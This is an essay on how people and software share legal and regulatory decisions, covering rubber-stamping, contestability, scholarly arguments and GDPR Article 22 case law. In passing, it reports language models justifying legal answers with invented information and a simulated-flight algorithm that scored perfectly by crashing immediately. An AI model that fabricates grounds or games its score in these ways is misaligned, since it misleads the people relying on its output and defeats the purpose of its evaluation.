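# Human-in-the-Loop and Dialogic Models for Automating Legal and Regulatory Decisions

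## How people and machines can share a legal decision

Courts, public agencies and arbitration bodies make binding decisions, such as who receives a benefit, who pays a fine, or which of two companies owes the other money. Much of the work behind these decisions is reading, sorting, calculating and drafting. Software does a growing share of this work, while people approve the results, correct them or hear complaints about them. Designs for dividing the work differ in what the software does and when a person steps in. They also differ in whether the decision subject (the person or organisation whose rights or duties the decision affects) can say anything that changes the outcome.

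Lawyers distinguish adjudication, which decides an individual case under existing rules, from rulemaking, which produces general binding rules, usually after an agency has consulted the public. A person in adjudication answers a case against them in particular. Thousands of people may comment on a draft rule, and software can sort their comments, but the agency is not deciding any individual's case.

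In a hypothetical adjudication, a claimant receives a benefit that depends on her income. The agency obtains her bank record, which shows a deposit of 1,200 euros that she never declared, and wants to recover the benefit it believes it overpaid. She truthfully explains that a friend was repaying a loan, which does not count as income under the agency's rules. She lent the money the previous autumn, before the period the bank record covers, so nothing in the agency's file supports her.

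Automation can blur the line between interpreting a rule and making one. A programmer who writes "every undeclared deposit counts as income" into the agency's software settles a question of interpretation for all claimants at once. That comes close to making a rule, and it happens without any consultation.

### What the software does

Coded rules are the simplest kind of automation. A program checks whether a condition holds and returns one outcome or another; in the overpayment case, it compares declared income with deposits and computes the difference. Such programs suit cases that depend on a few facts in official registers. In *Automation in Action*, a study of Hungarian administration, Csatlós accepts that they reduce authorities' work in straightforward matters. However, the programs apply a rule the same way every time, even when the rule is wrong or a fact is missing.

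Statistical prediction uses past cases to produce a probability or score, such as the probability that a prisoner will reoffend or that an account contains undeclared earnings. The score describes people who resemble the person the decision is about. *Put Dialectics into the Machine* (Sarra, 2020) points out that what holds for a population need not hold for an individual. Even if nine in ten undeclared deposits of a certain size were earnings, a particular claimant's deposit of that size might not be.

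Language models, which learn from large bodies of text, can read a file, summarise it and draft a letter demanding repayment, but they tend to make things up. Steging, van Leeuwen and Zbiegień (2026), in *Investigating Multi-Agent Deliberation in Law*, found that models answering legal test questions sometimes justified their answers with information that was not in the source text. For example, some justifications for answers to a question about location tracking referred to phone-number data.

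Working systems mix these kinds. *Contestable Camera Cars* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2023) describes how Amsterdam enforces paid parking with camera cars. Image recognition reads the licence plate, and a simple lookup in the national parking register then checks whether anyone has paid or holds a permit.

### The case for efficiency and the guarantees at stake

Agencies automate to clear backlogs, cut costs and treat like cases alike. Alfrink and colleagues note that traditional parking enforcement soon costs more than it brings in outside the densest urban areas. *Automating Document Intelligence in Statutory City Planning* (Malmqvist and Barber, 2026) reports a controlled trial in which the median time per document was 35 seconds with the system and 65 without it. Saving half a minute per document matters only to an office that handles tens of thousands of them, as planning offices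 may. Consistency is a stronger argument for coded rules than for language models, whose output can vary from one run to the next. But if an agency consistently applies a rule that misclassifies loan repayments, it will misclassify all of them.

These gains have to be weighed against the guarantees that legal systems attach to decisions about individuals, which statutes and courts enforce with varying strictness. People are entitled to notice that a decision is coming or has been made, and on what grounds, and to a hearing where they can answer. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models as Legal Decision Tools*, add that a hearing is fair only if the decision-maker has not already made up their mind and is open to persuasion by what the party says. They also limit this openness, because a judge who simply agrees with whoever argues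 best, or last, is not exercising judgment.

Reasons are a separate guarantee. A reasoned decision states the facts found, the rule applied and why the losing arguments failed. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) draws on the legal scholar Cobbe, who distinguishes an explanation of how a decision came about from the reasons for it, and warns that public bodies may justify their decisions after the event. For example, "The program matched a deposit in March" is an explanation, while "The agency rejects the account of a loan because the claimant named no lender" is a reason that the claimant can challenge. Galetta and Hofmann (2023), writing on automated decisions in European administrations, hold that detailed reasoning about the information and data used is a precondition for any kind of human review. In Hungary, however, the refusals that people challenge are often so simplified that judicial review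 of them becomes meaningless, according to Csatlós.

Contestability is the practical ability to challenge a decision, its facts or its rules, and to get it changed. Some scholars define it more narrowly than others. *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt* (2024), a study of public defenders in the United States who face AI evidence, sorts the literature by who contests, what they contest (one output, one decision or the whole system) and when. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) holds that people can contest a decision if they are told enough to support a demand for its withdrawal. Information alone seems insufficient for legal purposes, because the claimant may know which deposit caused the demand and still have no one to hear the challenge. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) offers a more demanding test, which asks whether an affected person can see how to challenge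 the decision, obtain prompt and impartial reconsideration, and receive both an explanation and a remedy. Impartial reconsideration requires the last guarantee, independent review by someone who did not make the decision and has the power to change it.

*Counterfactual Explanations* notes that having an official decide on a machine's advice can complicate contesting the decision, because the decision subject has to understand both the machine's recommendation and how the official interpreted it.

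### Where the person stands

A person can take part in an automated process at several points. An official may have to approve every decision before it takes effect. An official may review only the cases that the software marks as doubtful, while the rest go through. A supervisor may watch the system as a whole and intervene when something looks wrong. Or a person may be involved only in hearing appeals.

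Amsterdam's parking fines combine some of these positions. If nobody has paid within five minutes of the scan, an inspector examines four photographs, checks that the software read the plate correctly and looks for circumstances such as unloading or a stop at a traffic light. In doubtful cases the inspector sends a colleague on a scooter to look. The car's owner then has six weeks to appeal through a website that shows the photographs.

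Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, propose sorting such arrangements by causation, according to what would happen if the person did nothing. If no decision would be made, the person's involvement is constitutive, meaning that it is part of making the decision, and they call the arrangement "human-in-the-loop". If the decision would be made anyway and the person can only stop or change it, the involvement is corrective, and they call the arrangement "human-on-the-loop". The difference can look slight on an established scale of automation levels, where the two are adjacent. At level five the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level six it gives the human a limited time to veto before proceeding. But if the official falls ill for a week, every case stops at level five, while the computer continues to carry out its suggestions at level six.

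The classification depends on which process one examines. An official who handles exceptions is a gate for those cases but has no part in the others. The effect of supervision also depends on its timing. A supervisor who watches in real time can stop the current decision, one who audits the logs each week changes how the system treats later cases, and one who sets limits in advance restricts what the system may do. Appeals do not fit neatly into this scheme because they come after the decision, as audits do, but can change it.

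On this account, a design is human-in-the-loop if an official must sign the decisions, even when signing has become routine, so the label alone does not guarantee meaningful review. The official may be rubber-stamping, that is, approving proposed decisions without considering their merits. One cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice without checking it enough. Sarra describes another cause, which can affect even attentive reviewers (the officials, judges or arbitrators who check automated outputs and can change them). A reviewer who departs from a system with a good record must explain to the organisation why the system failed this time, while one who confirms its output need not explain anything. Training people to be more alert would not change that incentive.

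Baum and Laux also ask whether the reviewer could have formed the same judgment independently of the system. A judge who weighs a risk score alongside the file and her own impression of the defendant could have done so. An official who reads only a language model's summary of the file probably could not, because the official never sees what the summary leaves out. Baum and Laux therefore reserve the term "human oversight" for people who are prepared, and in a position, to monitor a system and intervene effectively. Where the same official both operates the process and monitors it, they recommend a further check at another level of the organisation.

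The term "human-in-the-loop" has no settled meaning, and one competing usage nearly reverses it. *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?* (Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues, 2024) classifies systems by who holds control. It calls a system human-in-the-loop when the AI decides and people give it corrections, as when viewers flag unsuitable videos to a recommendation program. In an AI-in-the-loop system, a person decides with the AI's help and could carry on without it. Malmqvist and Barber apply this contrast to their planning system, using "human-in-the-loop" to mean that the AI acts alone and passes exceptions to a person. They call their own design AI-in-the-loop because planning officers confirm everything.

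Their system serves planning authorities in the United Kingdom, which must publish planning application documents while protecting the personal data in them. The software reads each document and fills in fields such as title, date and scale, which a planning officer corrects and saves. It also lists the names, addresses, emails and signatures it finds, and the officer confirms each item before anything is redacted. On site plans, it marks features such as the north arrow and scale bar, a coded rule checks whether the stated scale is acceptable, and the officer confirms or overrides the finding. An audit log records suggestions and selections. Under Baum and Laux's test, this is clearly a human-in-the-loop design, because nothing happens without the officer. Their test is the safer one for legal purposes because it depends on whether a person must act before an automated output takes legal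 effect.

At such a gate, the officer approves or rejects only what the software lists. In a controlled trial on 440 documents, the software found 97 per cent of names and 92 per cent of signatures. An officer would catch the remaining signatures, roughly 8 per cent, only by reading the document as if the software were not there. Users accepted 92 per cent of suggestions, but that rate could reflect either good suggestions or light checking. The trial preceded a pilot that began in four authorities in autumn 2025.

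### When an exchange of reasons can change the result

None of these positions requires anyone to talk to the claimant. European data protection law gives people subject to some automated decisions a right to human intervention and a right to contest the decision. Sarra argues that if a qualified person rechecks the system and confirms its output without any dialogue with the person concerned, human intervention has taken place but a contest has not. The word "contest" comes from the *litis contestatio* of Roman procedure, the moment when the parties fixed the terms of the dispute for judgment. A contest in this sense includes a chance to answer, a chance to bring evidence and a decision-maker equally distant from both sides.

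A dialogic model is designed so that affected people or officials exchange reasons with the system or the decision-maker, and this exchange can change the outcome. A system with a comment box is not dialogic if no one with authority reads the comments.

The claimant's most important exchange is with the decision-maker. She learns what the agency believes and why, she replies, and the agency must address her reply. Alfrink and colleagues similarly describe contestable AI as a procedural relationship between decision subjects and the people who control the system. The agency could also automate its side of the exchange. Sarra finds nothing in the text of the European rules that clearly forbids using a second program to settle disputes about the first, but doubts that a defence so specific to one person's situation can be left to statistical methods.

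The other main exchange is between the official and the system. Natarajan and colleagues give a medical example in which a physician prescribes oral steroids to a patient with an injured knee, and the software flags the patient's diabetes as a reason not to. The physician either replies that relieving acute pain matters more or, not having known about the diabetes, changes the prescription. A benefits official could likewise query the software about which entry supports the label "income", and the software could prompt the official for supporting evidence when the official departs from its recommendation. Such an exchange may improve the decision considerably, but the claimant takes no part in it, and it can draw only on what the official already knows and what is already in the file.

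The same limit applies to debates among AI agents. Steging and colleagues simulated a court in which one language model argued for "yes" as plaintiff, another argued for "no" as defendant, the plaintiff replied, and a third model gave judgment. They compared this and two other multi-agent designs with a single model on 1,250 yes-or-no questions, most of them legal. The average F1 scores, a measure of accuracy, of all four systems were within 1.5 points of one another. The multi-agent designs disagreed with the single model on about 7.5 to 10 per cent of questions, and were right in about half of those cases. Other researchers have simulated more of the trial procedure. *Civil Court Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) follows the five stages of a Chinese civil trial, and the judge in *AgenticSimLaw* (2026), a mock juvenile court, records its provisional verdict and its confidence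 as the argument proceeds.

Steging and colleagues used a small model, GPT-5-mini, and stronger ones may well argue better. The objection to treating such a debate as a hearing would remain, because the agent that plays the defendant has no rights at stake and no memory of what happened. In the overpayment case, it could usefully prompt an official to consider whether the deposit was a repaid loan, but it would have no information about the money the claimant had lent a friend in the autumn. In one of the cases that *Chinese Court Simulation with LLM-Based Agent System* (2025) compares, the human judge had the bailiff hand a statement back to the defendant for verification. The simulated judge left out this step, which needs a real defendant.

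### The overpayment in four designs

Suppose first that an official approves every demand for repayment. The software matches the deposit, wrongly labels it income, calculates the overpayment and drafts a letter. Only the official can notice the mistake before the letter has legal effect. A single round sum from a private individual does not look like wages, so an attentive official may hold the case and ask about it. But an official with two hundred files to clear will see a real deposit, a correct calculation and a well-written letter, and sign. The claimant could explain the deposit in a minute but does not yet know it is in question.

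If officials review only exceptions, they will probably never see this case. The software correctly gives the match a high confidence score, because the deposit exists. The mistake is treating the deposit as income, which the score does not measure. Before the demand goes out, only whoever decided which cases count as exceptions can correct the error. That person could send every isolated private transfer to an official, but only if they had realized that such transfers are often not income.

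A supervisor sees overall figures for several thousand demands a month and will not notice the claimant's unless they happen to open it while there is still time to stop it. After some months the supervisor may see a pattern, for instance that the agency ends up refunding an unusual share of demands based on one private transfer. The supervisor can then change the rule, which protects later claimants but does not help this one unless somebody also reopens the old cases. A limit set in advance would have helped this claimant more, such as a ban on demanding repayment because of a single deposit before the agency has asked the claimant about it.

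If a person reviews the case only on appeal, the demand takes effect before that review. The claimant now notices the error at once if the letter identifies the deposit. If it refers only to "undeclared income", she has to guess what she is answering. She can produce the bank statement from the autumn, and an appeal officer with authority over the facts can cancel the demand. By then the agency may already be deducting money from her benefit, and the error is corrected only if she understands the letter, meets the deadline and has kept the statement. Claimants in the same position who do not appeal stay wrongly in debt, and the agency may count their silence as evidence that its system works.

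Any of these designs can include a dialogic step. Before deciding, the agency writes to the claimant, names the deposit and the rule, and asks where the money came from. She answers and attaches the earlier statement. Someone with power over the outcome reads the answer, and the final decision says why it accepts or rejects her account of a loan. Formal models can represent this exchange as a set of arguments and attach numbers to them, but it helps the claimant simply because she knows about the loan and can explain it before the debt exists. The agency has to send a letter, wait and read the reply in every case, including the many in which the deposit was income after all, and this uses up part of the time that the software saved.

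## Arguments over machine reasons and human judgment

Writing to the claimant about her deposit and having an official read her answer takes time. An agency might prefer to spend that time improving its software until it classifies deposits as accurately as a careful official would. It would then be hard to explain, in terms of accuracy alone, what the claimant lost by having no person consider her case. Legal scholars have offered different accounts of that loss, and these call for different designs.

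### Considering the losing side's case

Pasquale (2025) argues in *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners* that accountability requires the state to explain to the people it burdens why it acted as it did, and to answer any arguments they have made against the burden. A language model can write something that looks like an answer, but in Pasquale's view it only predicts which words are likely to come next, and nobody has thought about the arguments it appears to address. He concludes that in many cases the law should require humans to articulate the reasons for automated decisions, in response to applicants' and litigants' arguments.

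Pasquale exempts simple, low-stakes decisions. If a video shows a driver passing a red light, a short computer-generated description of the event is enough explanation. Someone who applies online for a fishing licence can accept an automated answer, provided they can appeal to a person reasonably soon and nearby. He thinks such cases are relatively rare. Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025), in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, give a reason to keep the exemption narrow. They cite scandals such as Robodebt, in which the Australian government wrongly demanded money from benefit recipients, as evidence that cases which seem easy to automate can lead to large-scale abuses. Without the claimant's explanation of the deposit, the overpayment case would also look simple.

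One could reply to Pasquale that judges and ministers have long signed documents written by their staff. He answers that clerks apply legal reasoning to a world they have experienced, whereas a language model has no felt experience from which to understand what losing would mean to an applicant. He adds that some legal duties require decision-makers to consider a party's submissions personally, so even a good summary is not enough, as Australian judges held in *Tickner v Chapman*. The argument about summaries is stronger because it does not depend on how language models work, but it applies equally to any decision-maker who relies on a human clerk's summary and never looks at the file. In the overpayment case, a summary might state that the claimant "disputes the classification of the deposit". An official who read only this would not know that she had mentioned a loan or attached a bank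 statement.

Pasquale does not expect a minister to read every page when the submissions run to more than 700. He thinks the minister should personally consider the core arguments. If there are too many cases for that, he thinks the state may need more decision-makers.

Adam Samaha, a law professor whom Pasquale quotes, defends some rubber-stamping. He argues that it need not be self-serving, since an organisation may use it to make good decisions without using too many resources or to cope with too much work. Suppose an office has 100 hours for 200 files, 20 of which are difficult. If officials spend half an hour on every file, the difficult ones get ten hours in total. If they sign the 180 easy files after a minute each, they have 97 hours left, or nearly five for each difficult file. This helps only if the office can tell in advance which files are difficult. The claimant's file looks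 easy, so it would get only a minute even if it were difficult.

Samaha's defence is also weaker when software prepares the recommendations. A caseworker may have considered the claimant's argument even if the supervisor signs the recommendation without reading it. But if an official signs a language model's recommendation unread, no person has considered the argument. The mistake may also be hard to undo, because courts in the United States traditionally defer to earlier findings of fact. Experts have warned that courts might be unable to overturn an error that a referee approved using Nevada's AI tool for unemployment benefits.

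Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a decision-maker thought about a case. Samaha considers "thoughtfulness audits" but has doubts about them because rubber-stamping is hard to define and verify, audits cost money, and the people with the power to impose them are not always the ones calling for more effort. Language models make the problem worse. A detailed refutation of the losing side's case used to be some evidence that its author had worked through the case, because writing one took effort, but a model can now produce one in seconds.

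### Correlations and legal reasons

Pasquale is mainly concerned with what the decision-maker does. Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, objects to the machine's decision itself, and his objection would apply even if the machine never made a mistake.

Afrouzi borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of a Martian who knows physics so well that it can predict human behaviour from the movement of particles. In Afrouzi's version, the Martian is a judge that predicts, word for word, the judgment a human judge would have written, and issues it. A "syntax monster" does the same using only patterns in earlier texts. Suppose one of them orders Tom to pay Chris ten shillings, and Tom asks why. The Martian can truthfully answer only that, given the arrangement of particles, a human judge would have printed this order. The monster can cite only patterns in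 the characters that make up texts. These answers explain where the order came from, but give Tom no reason why he ought to pay.

Afrouzi's argument then has three premises:

1. The basis of a human decision can easily include something normative, such as a rule, a precedent or a legal value, and often does.
2. A decision whose basis includes nothing normative is undesirable.
3. The basis of an AI decision includes nothing normative, because AI works by correlation.

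He concludes that AI decisions are undesirable in a way that human decisions need not be. He deliberately sets a low standard. Even a judge who mechanically applies a bad rule meets it, because "there is a rule" is at least the right sort of answer to Tom's question. The argument does not count against using AI for economic forecasts, which need no normative basis, or against breathalysers, which only supply a fact that triggers a legal demand.

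By contrast, the legal scholar Eugene Volokh thinks that once AI judges can write persuasive legal arguments, there will be little reason to prefer human judges for most legal questions. He asks an AI judge to offer reasons that support its decision, not to explain how it reached the decision. Afrouzi replies that an onlooker could also write a justification for the Martian's order, but the order would still rest on the arrangement of particles. His reply is most convincing where the law leaves several outcomes open. He argues that an outcome in such cases is right partly because a defensible procedure produced it, and that adding good reasons afterwards cannot make up for the lack of such a procedure.

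Human judges may not know their own reasons either. Metikoš and van Domselaar report that Zerilli and colleagues see a double standard in demands to know how a machine really works. A judge's mood or upbringing may shape a judgment without appearing in it, and litigants contest the facts and reasons it does state. Afrouzi answers that if human judges also lacked real reasons, this would discredit human judging but would not justify using machines. Zerilli and colleagues make a narrower point, however, and if stated reasons are enough for contesting a human judgment, Afrouzi still has to show what a litigant could do with a judge's actual reasons that they could not do with a machine's stated ones.

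The premise that AI decisions rest only on correlation is also open to challenge. Afrouzi regards correlation as inherent to data-driven computing, which he says predicts what people will regard as correct. However, how a system learned is a separate question from how it reaches a particular result. Law students also learn from past cases, and eventually they can apply a rule to facts that none of those cases contained. Philosophers since Wittgenstein have distinguished following a rule from merely behaving in accordance with it, and researchers would have to study a given model's internal processing to find out which it does. The thought experiment cannot settle this, because Afrouzi stipulates that the monster uses only textual patterns.

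How the argument applies to simple coded rules is less clear. A program that refuses a benefit above an income limit applies a rule that people wrote, so its result seems to meet Afrouzi's low standard. But he also rejects automated payment orders, which judges copy from software into their judgments, and he does not specify whether the software predicts or merely calculates.

One objection Afrouzi finds powerful is that juries give verdicts without reasons. A possible response, he suggests, is that juries decide questions of fact, for which correlations may be good enough, and only questions of law need normative reasons. He is not sure this response succeeds. If it does, it leaves the claimant with little protection. Whether her deposit was a repaid loan is a question of fact, so a program could decide it by correlation, and a person would only have to apply the rule that counts earnings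 but not loan repayments.

### When a person adopts the machine's reasons

An official might read the model's draft, find its reasons convincing and sign it. Afrouzi accepts that a fresh review by a person may make up for the missing rationale in an AI's decision, but he thinks it also makes that decision redundant. He also thinks a court could not reserve fresh review for appeals, because everyone who lost would have the same ground for appealing.

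Even if the AI's output is redundant as a decision, it could still be useful as a draft. Judges often adopt arguments from briefs by one side's paid lawyers, and the resulting judgments still have reasons. The origin of an argument does not matter if the person adopting it has understood it, has checked it against the file and would have rejected it if it were bad. Afrouzi's objection therefore does not defeat a decision that meets these conditions, though it does apply if the official would have signed whatever reasons the draft contained. Afrouzi expects this to happen, because overworked or apathetic judges will find it hard to resist a ready-made justification.

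How much time a draft saves depends on what the official has to check. Confirming that a cited rule exists and that the sums are right may take much less time than writing the decision. Finding what the draft has left out, which is the only problem in the overpayment case, takes longer because the official has to read the file.

*Towards a New Grammar of Reasoning for Artificial Legal Intelligence* (2026) adds the condition that reviewers must have epistemic authority, meaning that they can judge the matter for themselves. To do so, they must be able to trace the system's reasoning, data sources and chain of inference. Otherwise, human oversight becomes "a nominal approval mechanism". This condition is hard to meet with language models because the explanation a model writes may not describe what produced its answer. An official can still review a single case by checking each stated reason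 against the law and the evidence, but an official looking for a fault that affects thousands of cases needs to know what produced the results.

### Why the claimant has to take part

An official could do all of this alone, without hearing from the claimant. Sarra's distinction between human intervention and a contest addresses this possibility. If an official's solitary recheck counted as both, the right to contest would add nothing, so a contest has to involve an exchange with the person affected. The legal scholar Marco Almada similarly argues for contestability by design, which means that developers make a system open to challenge from the start. In the overpayment case, the software would have to record which deposit and which rule led to the demand. Without that record, even a sympathetic appeal officer might be unable to tell the claimant what she has to answer.

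An agency could object that these exchanges waste money if most claimants have nothing to add. Whether the objection holds depends on the purpose of contestation. Metikoš and van Domselaar compare four theories of procedural justice that differ on this purpose and on whether an explanation of an AI system must be faithful, meaning that it reflects how the system actually works.

| Theory | Why litigants should be able to contest | Whether explanations must be faithful |
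|---|---|---|
| Law and economics | Contests prevent costly errors, and are worthwhile if they save more than they cost | Faithful explanations are more useful for finding errors, but large savings can justify doing without them |
| Dworkin's rights-based theory | Litigants have a moral right to the correct outcome | Yes, unless the simpler models that allow it would make more errors |
| Dignitarian theory | Litigants are rational agents who should take part in decisions about them | No, plausible reasons that litigants can debate are enough |
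| Relational theory | Courts should treat litigants as equals and listen to them | No, if the explanation conveys fairness and care |

Richard Posner's version of law and economics aims to minimise the combined cost of wrong decisions and of the procedure itself. By that standard, a hearing that costs 80 euros is hard to justify if it prevents, on average, 30 euros' worth of error. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin would object that a wrong decision does the claimant a moral harm that society cannot simply offset against its savings. But he does not think she has a right to the most accurate procedure possible, and he leaves the amount spent on preventing such harm to democratic decision. Even on Posner's approach, the calculation changes when software makes the same mistake in many cases, because one successful challenge could alert the agency to all of them.

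The dignitarian and relational theories explain why a hearing might matter even if it changes nothing. Critics warn that this view can turn into "procedural fetishism", in which an institution values its procedures regardless of what they achieve. Meyerson and Mackenzie, who defend the relational theory, define "voice" as the willingness of authorities to listen attentively even when the speaker has no chance of influencing the outcome. A procedure can offer voice in this sense without being dialogic, because the claimant could feel respected after a courteous meeting that had no chance of changing what they owe.

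Metikoš and van Domselaar prefer the relational theory because it recognises that real litigants differ in money, time and knowledge. They also require contestation to be effective, so they want explanations that are faithful and specific to the case, even if this sometimes means using a less accurate system. One objection is that neither litigants nor their lawyers can usually audit an AI system, so explanations give them only the illusion of control. How serious this is depends on what they are contesting. The claimant can contest the agency's decision without an audit if she knows which deposit it counted as income, because she knows more about that deposit than anyone else involved. She would find it much harder to challenge a fraud score calculated from several hundred variables.

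### Whether hybrids hollow out judgment

Combining AI with a human judge might seem to answer both the efficiency argument and the objections to it. In *Democratic legitimacy of AI in judicial decision-making*, Vidaki and Papakonstantinou propose a hybrid model of AI assistance with human oversight, and assess degrees of automation by their effects on impartiality, publicity and reasoning. They warn that a hybrid must not let judges' independent thinking be "crowded out" or let machines that decide by statistics gradually replace the judges.

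A hybrid can fail in this way even though the judge keeps the final word. A court's software might summarise the parties' submissions, retrieve the relevant law, propose an outcome and draft the reasons, which the judge then edits and signs. If the summary leaves out the claimant's bank statement, the software will search for cases about undeclared income when it should search for cases about loans. The draft will then apply the law correctly to the wrong facts. The judge can reject the draft but will find no reason in it to do so.

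The argument that hybrids erode human judgment generalises from such cases. Judges form their views largely by reading, selecting and writing. If software does this work, judges have little basis of their own for testing its proposals, and they keep their authority without exercising the judgment that was supposed to justify it. This is a good argument against the imagined court but not against every hybrid. A court could limit the software to well-defined tasks such as transcription or checking calculations. It could also have judges read the submissions and note a provisional view before they open the draft. Both designs protect independent judgment but save less time.

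The effect may also grow over the years. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes a prediction by Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau that once diagnostic systems perform well enough, doctors who depart from their recommendations may risk liability. Doctors would then defer more often, their skills would decline, and their part in the decision would mean less. Judges do not face such malpractice suits, but a judge who has not drafted a decision for five years may lose some of the skill needed to recognise a bad one.

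Crootof and colleagues think lawmakers often add a person to a system for a poor reason. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts, working on air traffic control, listed what people do better and what machines do better. Engineers came to call this approach MABA-MABA, for "Men Are Better At" and "Machines Are Better At". A similar list for legal decisions contains a good deal of truth. People can bend a rule to fit an unusual case and answer questions about their reasons, but they are slow, expensive and inconsistent. Algorithms are fast and easy to copy, but they can fail in strange ways. One that was being trained to fly in a simulator learned to get a perfect score by crashing the plane immediately.

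Crootof and colleagues argue that adding a person to a machine creates a new system with its own problems, which lawmakers have to regulate as a whole. The combination won't necessarily have the strengths of both. For example, someone who is good at spotting unusual cases when handling them from the start may miss them after approving 200 correct recommendations in a day. Crootof and colleagues therefore recommend deciding what the person is there to do. They distinguish nine roles, including correcting errors, justifying decisions, protecting the dignity of those affected, taking responsibility and slowing the process down.

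Each of these roles requires something different. To correct errors in the overpayment case, an official needs access to bank records and enough time to examine them. To protect the claimant's dignity, the official probably has to talk to her, even if the demand turns out to be right. To take responsibility, the official needs real power to refuse, since otherwise the agency has only found someone to blame. If the agency only tells its officials to "review" decisions, they may reasonably assume that it cares most about how many they complete.

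Ben Green raises a more serious objection to government policies that require human involvement, whose number Crootof and colleagues, citing his work, put at over forty. He argues that people often cannot provide the oversight these policies expect, and that the policies nevertheless make flawed tools look acceptable. He would shift the burden from individual reviewers to institutions. If he is right, having a human in the loop can do harm, because an agency might never have introduced the tool without one. Metikoš and van Domselaar raise the same worry about explanations, which could legitimise systems that do not deserve it. They also report a reply from Kaminski and Urban, who concede that procedural rights do not solve every problem but hold that they are still valuable in themselves. That reply supports giving the claimant a hearing, but it does not justify having an official sign off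 on a decision without hearing from her.

### The case for automation

Defenders of automation point out that the human alternative is often bad. The British politician Robert Buckland notes that the Crown Courts of England and Wales ended 2022 with more than 60,000 outstanding cases. He expects AI to reduce such backlogs and make justice more accessible to people who cannot afford a lawyer. These benefits matter morally as well as financially, since a claimant who waits two years for a careful decision may lose her home in the meantime.

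Human decisions also vary for reasons that have nothing to do with the law. Crootof and colleagues cite research by Eren and Mocan, who found that juvenile court judges gave longer sentences, on average, in the week after the local university's football team unexpectedly lost. A more famous finding, that judges are harsher when they are hungry, is disputed. Coglianese and Lai argue in *Algorithm vs. Algorithm* (2022) that algorithms can do a variety of tasks better than people, though people will remain better at others. This argument poses a difficulty for critics of automation, because a fair test must compare the software with the officials an agency actually has.

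Afrouzi replies that backlogs result from underfunding, which is a political choice, so nobody has to choose between delay and AI judges. He is right that better funding belongs in the comparison. But the reply does little to help an agency that cannot increase its own budget, or people whose cases are already waiting.

Aziz Huq, in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), doubts that people should have the right his title describes and suggests a right to a well-calibrated machine decision instead. Roughly, a system is well calibrated if its probabilities match what happens, so that of all the deposits it rates 90 per cent likely to be earnings, nine in ten are. This would protect claimants as a group from a systematically overconfident system, but not the claimant whose deposit is the one in ten that isn't earnings. She can correct the system only if someone with authority hears what she knows.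 A right to a calibrated decision is therefore a better substitute for a reviewer who never speaks with the claimant than for a hearing.

### Which premises evidence can test

Some of these disagreements would remain even if all the facts were known. Two people could agree that hearings change one decision in a thousand and still disagree about whether the other 999 claimants should get one, because only one of them thinks a hearing is valuable for its own sake. Evidence about error rates cannot settle that disagreement or give the losing claimant a reason she can respond to, even when the result is correct. These questions require normative argument, and there is a strong case that an agency that takes money from someone owes her a reply to what she has said.

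It cannot establish that a particular design will produce such a reply. The empirical questions include whether offices can pick out the difficult files, whether officials who have read a persuasive draft still notice what it omits, whether checking takes less time than deciding, and whether claimants who receive a specific explanation use it. If experiments find that reviewers accept most wrong drafts, the case for human review as a way of correcting errors becomes much weaker. Even then, the claimant would need someone to tell about the loan, and removing the reviewer would be a mistake if the software made more errors alone than it did with a reviewer.

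## What statutes and courts require of reviewers and explanations

Legislatures and courts have already turned some of these arguments into rules. Depending on where she lives, the claimant who receives a demand for repayment may be able to object that no person really made the decision, that the agency did not explain it, or that the official who signed it never considered her answer. The legal tests for these objections vary by jurisdiction, so a procedure that is lawful in one country may be unlawful in another.

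### When a human counts

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The article covers simple coded rules as well as AI. An organisation may still take such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's rights. A benefits agency would normally need such a law.

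Under guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities, agencies can't avoid the rules on "solely" automated decisions just by having an official sign everything. The official's involvement must be more than a formality, and the official must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union further limited agencies' ability to avoid these rules by relying on the word "solely".

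That case is usually called SCHUFA, after the German credit agency involved. A lender refused OQ a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. The agency told OQ her score and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the actual decisions. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan. The Court of Justice held that where a score plays such a "determining role", calculating it is itself a decision under Article 22.

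The Court treated SCHUFA's calculation of the score as the decision, which came before any of the lender's staff saw OQ's application. It did not examine how carefully they had considered the application. If only the lender had made a decision, OQ might have had nobody to ask for an explanation, because the lender would not have known how SCHUFA had calculated the score. Verfassungsblog (2023) pointed out that the score counts as a decision because of a factual finding about how banks use it. The same score could fall outside Article 22 if banks often disregarded it.

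If an agency's officials sign almost every draft demand, the claimant could argue, by analogy with SCHUFA, that the draft is the decision. Her argument would be weaker than OQ's in one respect, because the agency both prepares and signs the draft and can therefore explain it. The agency might also reply that officials sign most drafts because most are right, but in SCHUFA the Court considered how strongly lenders relied on the scores, not how accurate the scores were.

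The Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person affected never invokes it, so it also covers claimants who do not appeal. A national law that authorises automated decisions must at least let people obtain human intervention, express their point of view and challenge the result. These rules may change. The Council of the European Union's *Presidency revised compromise text of the Digital Omnibus* (2026) shows that governments were still negotiating a separate proposal to amend the GDPR in April 2026.

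UK law has kept the word "solely", and the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* now defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision results from profiling, the automated assessment of personal characteristics such as reliability or finances. The Act does not set a minimum amount of involvement, but it allows a minister to specify by regulation which kinds of case count as having meaningful involvement. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report on automated decisions in the UK, says that review must be more than a token gesture and should be timely, meaningful and competent. On 31 March 2026, the data protection regulator opened a consultation on updated guidance.

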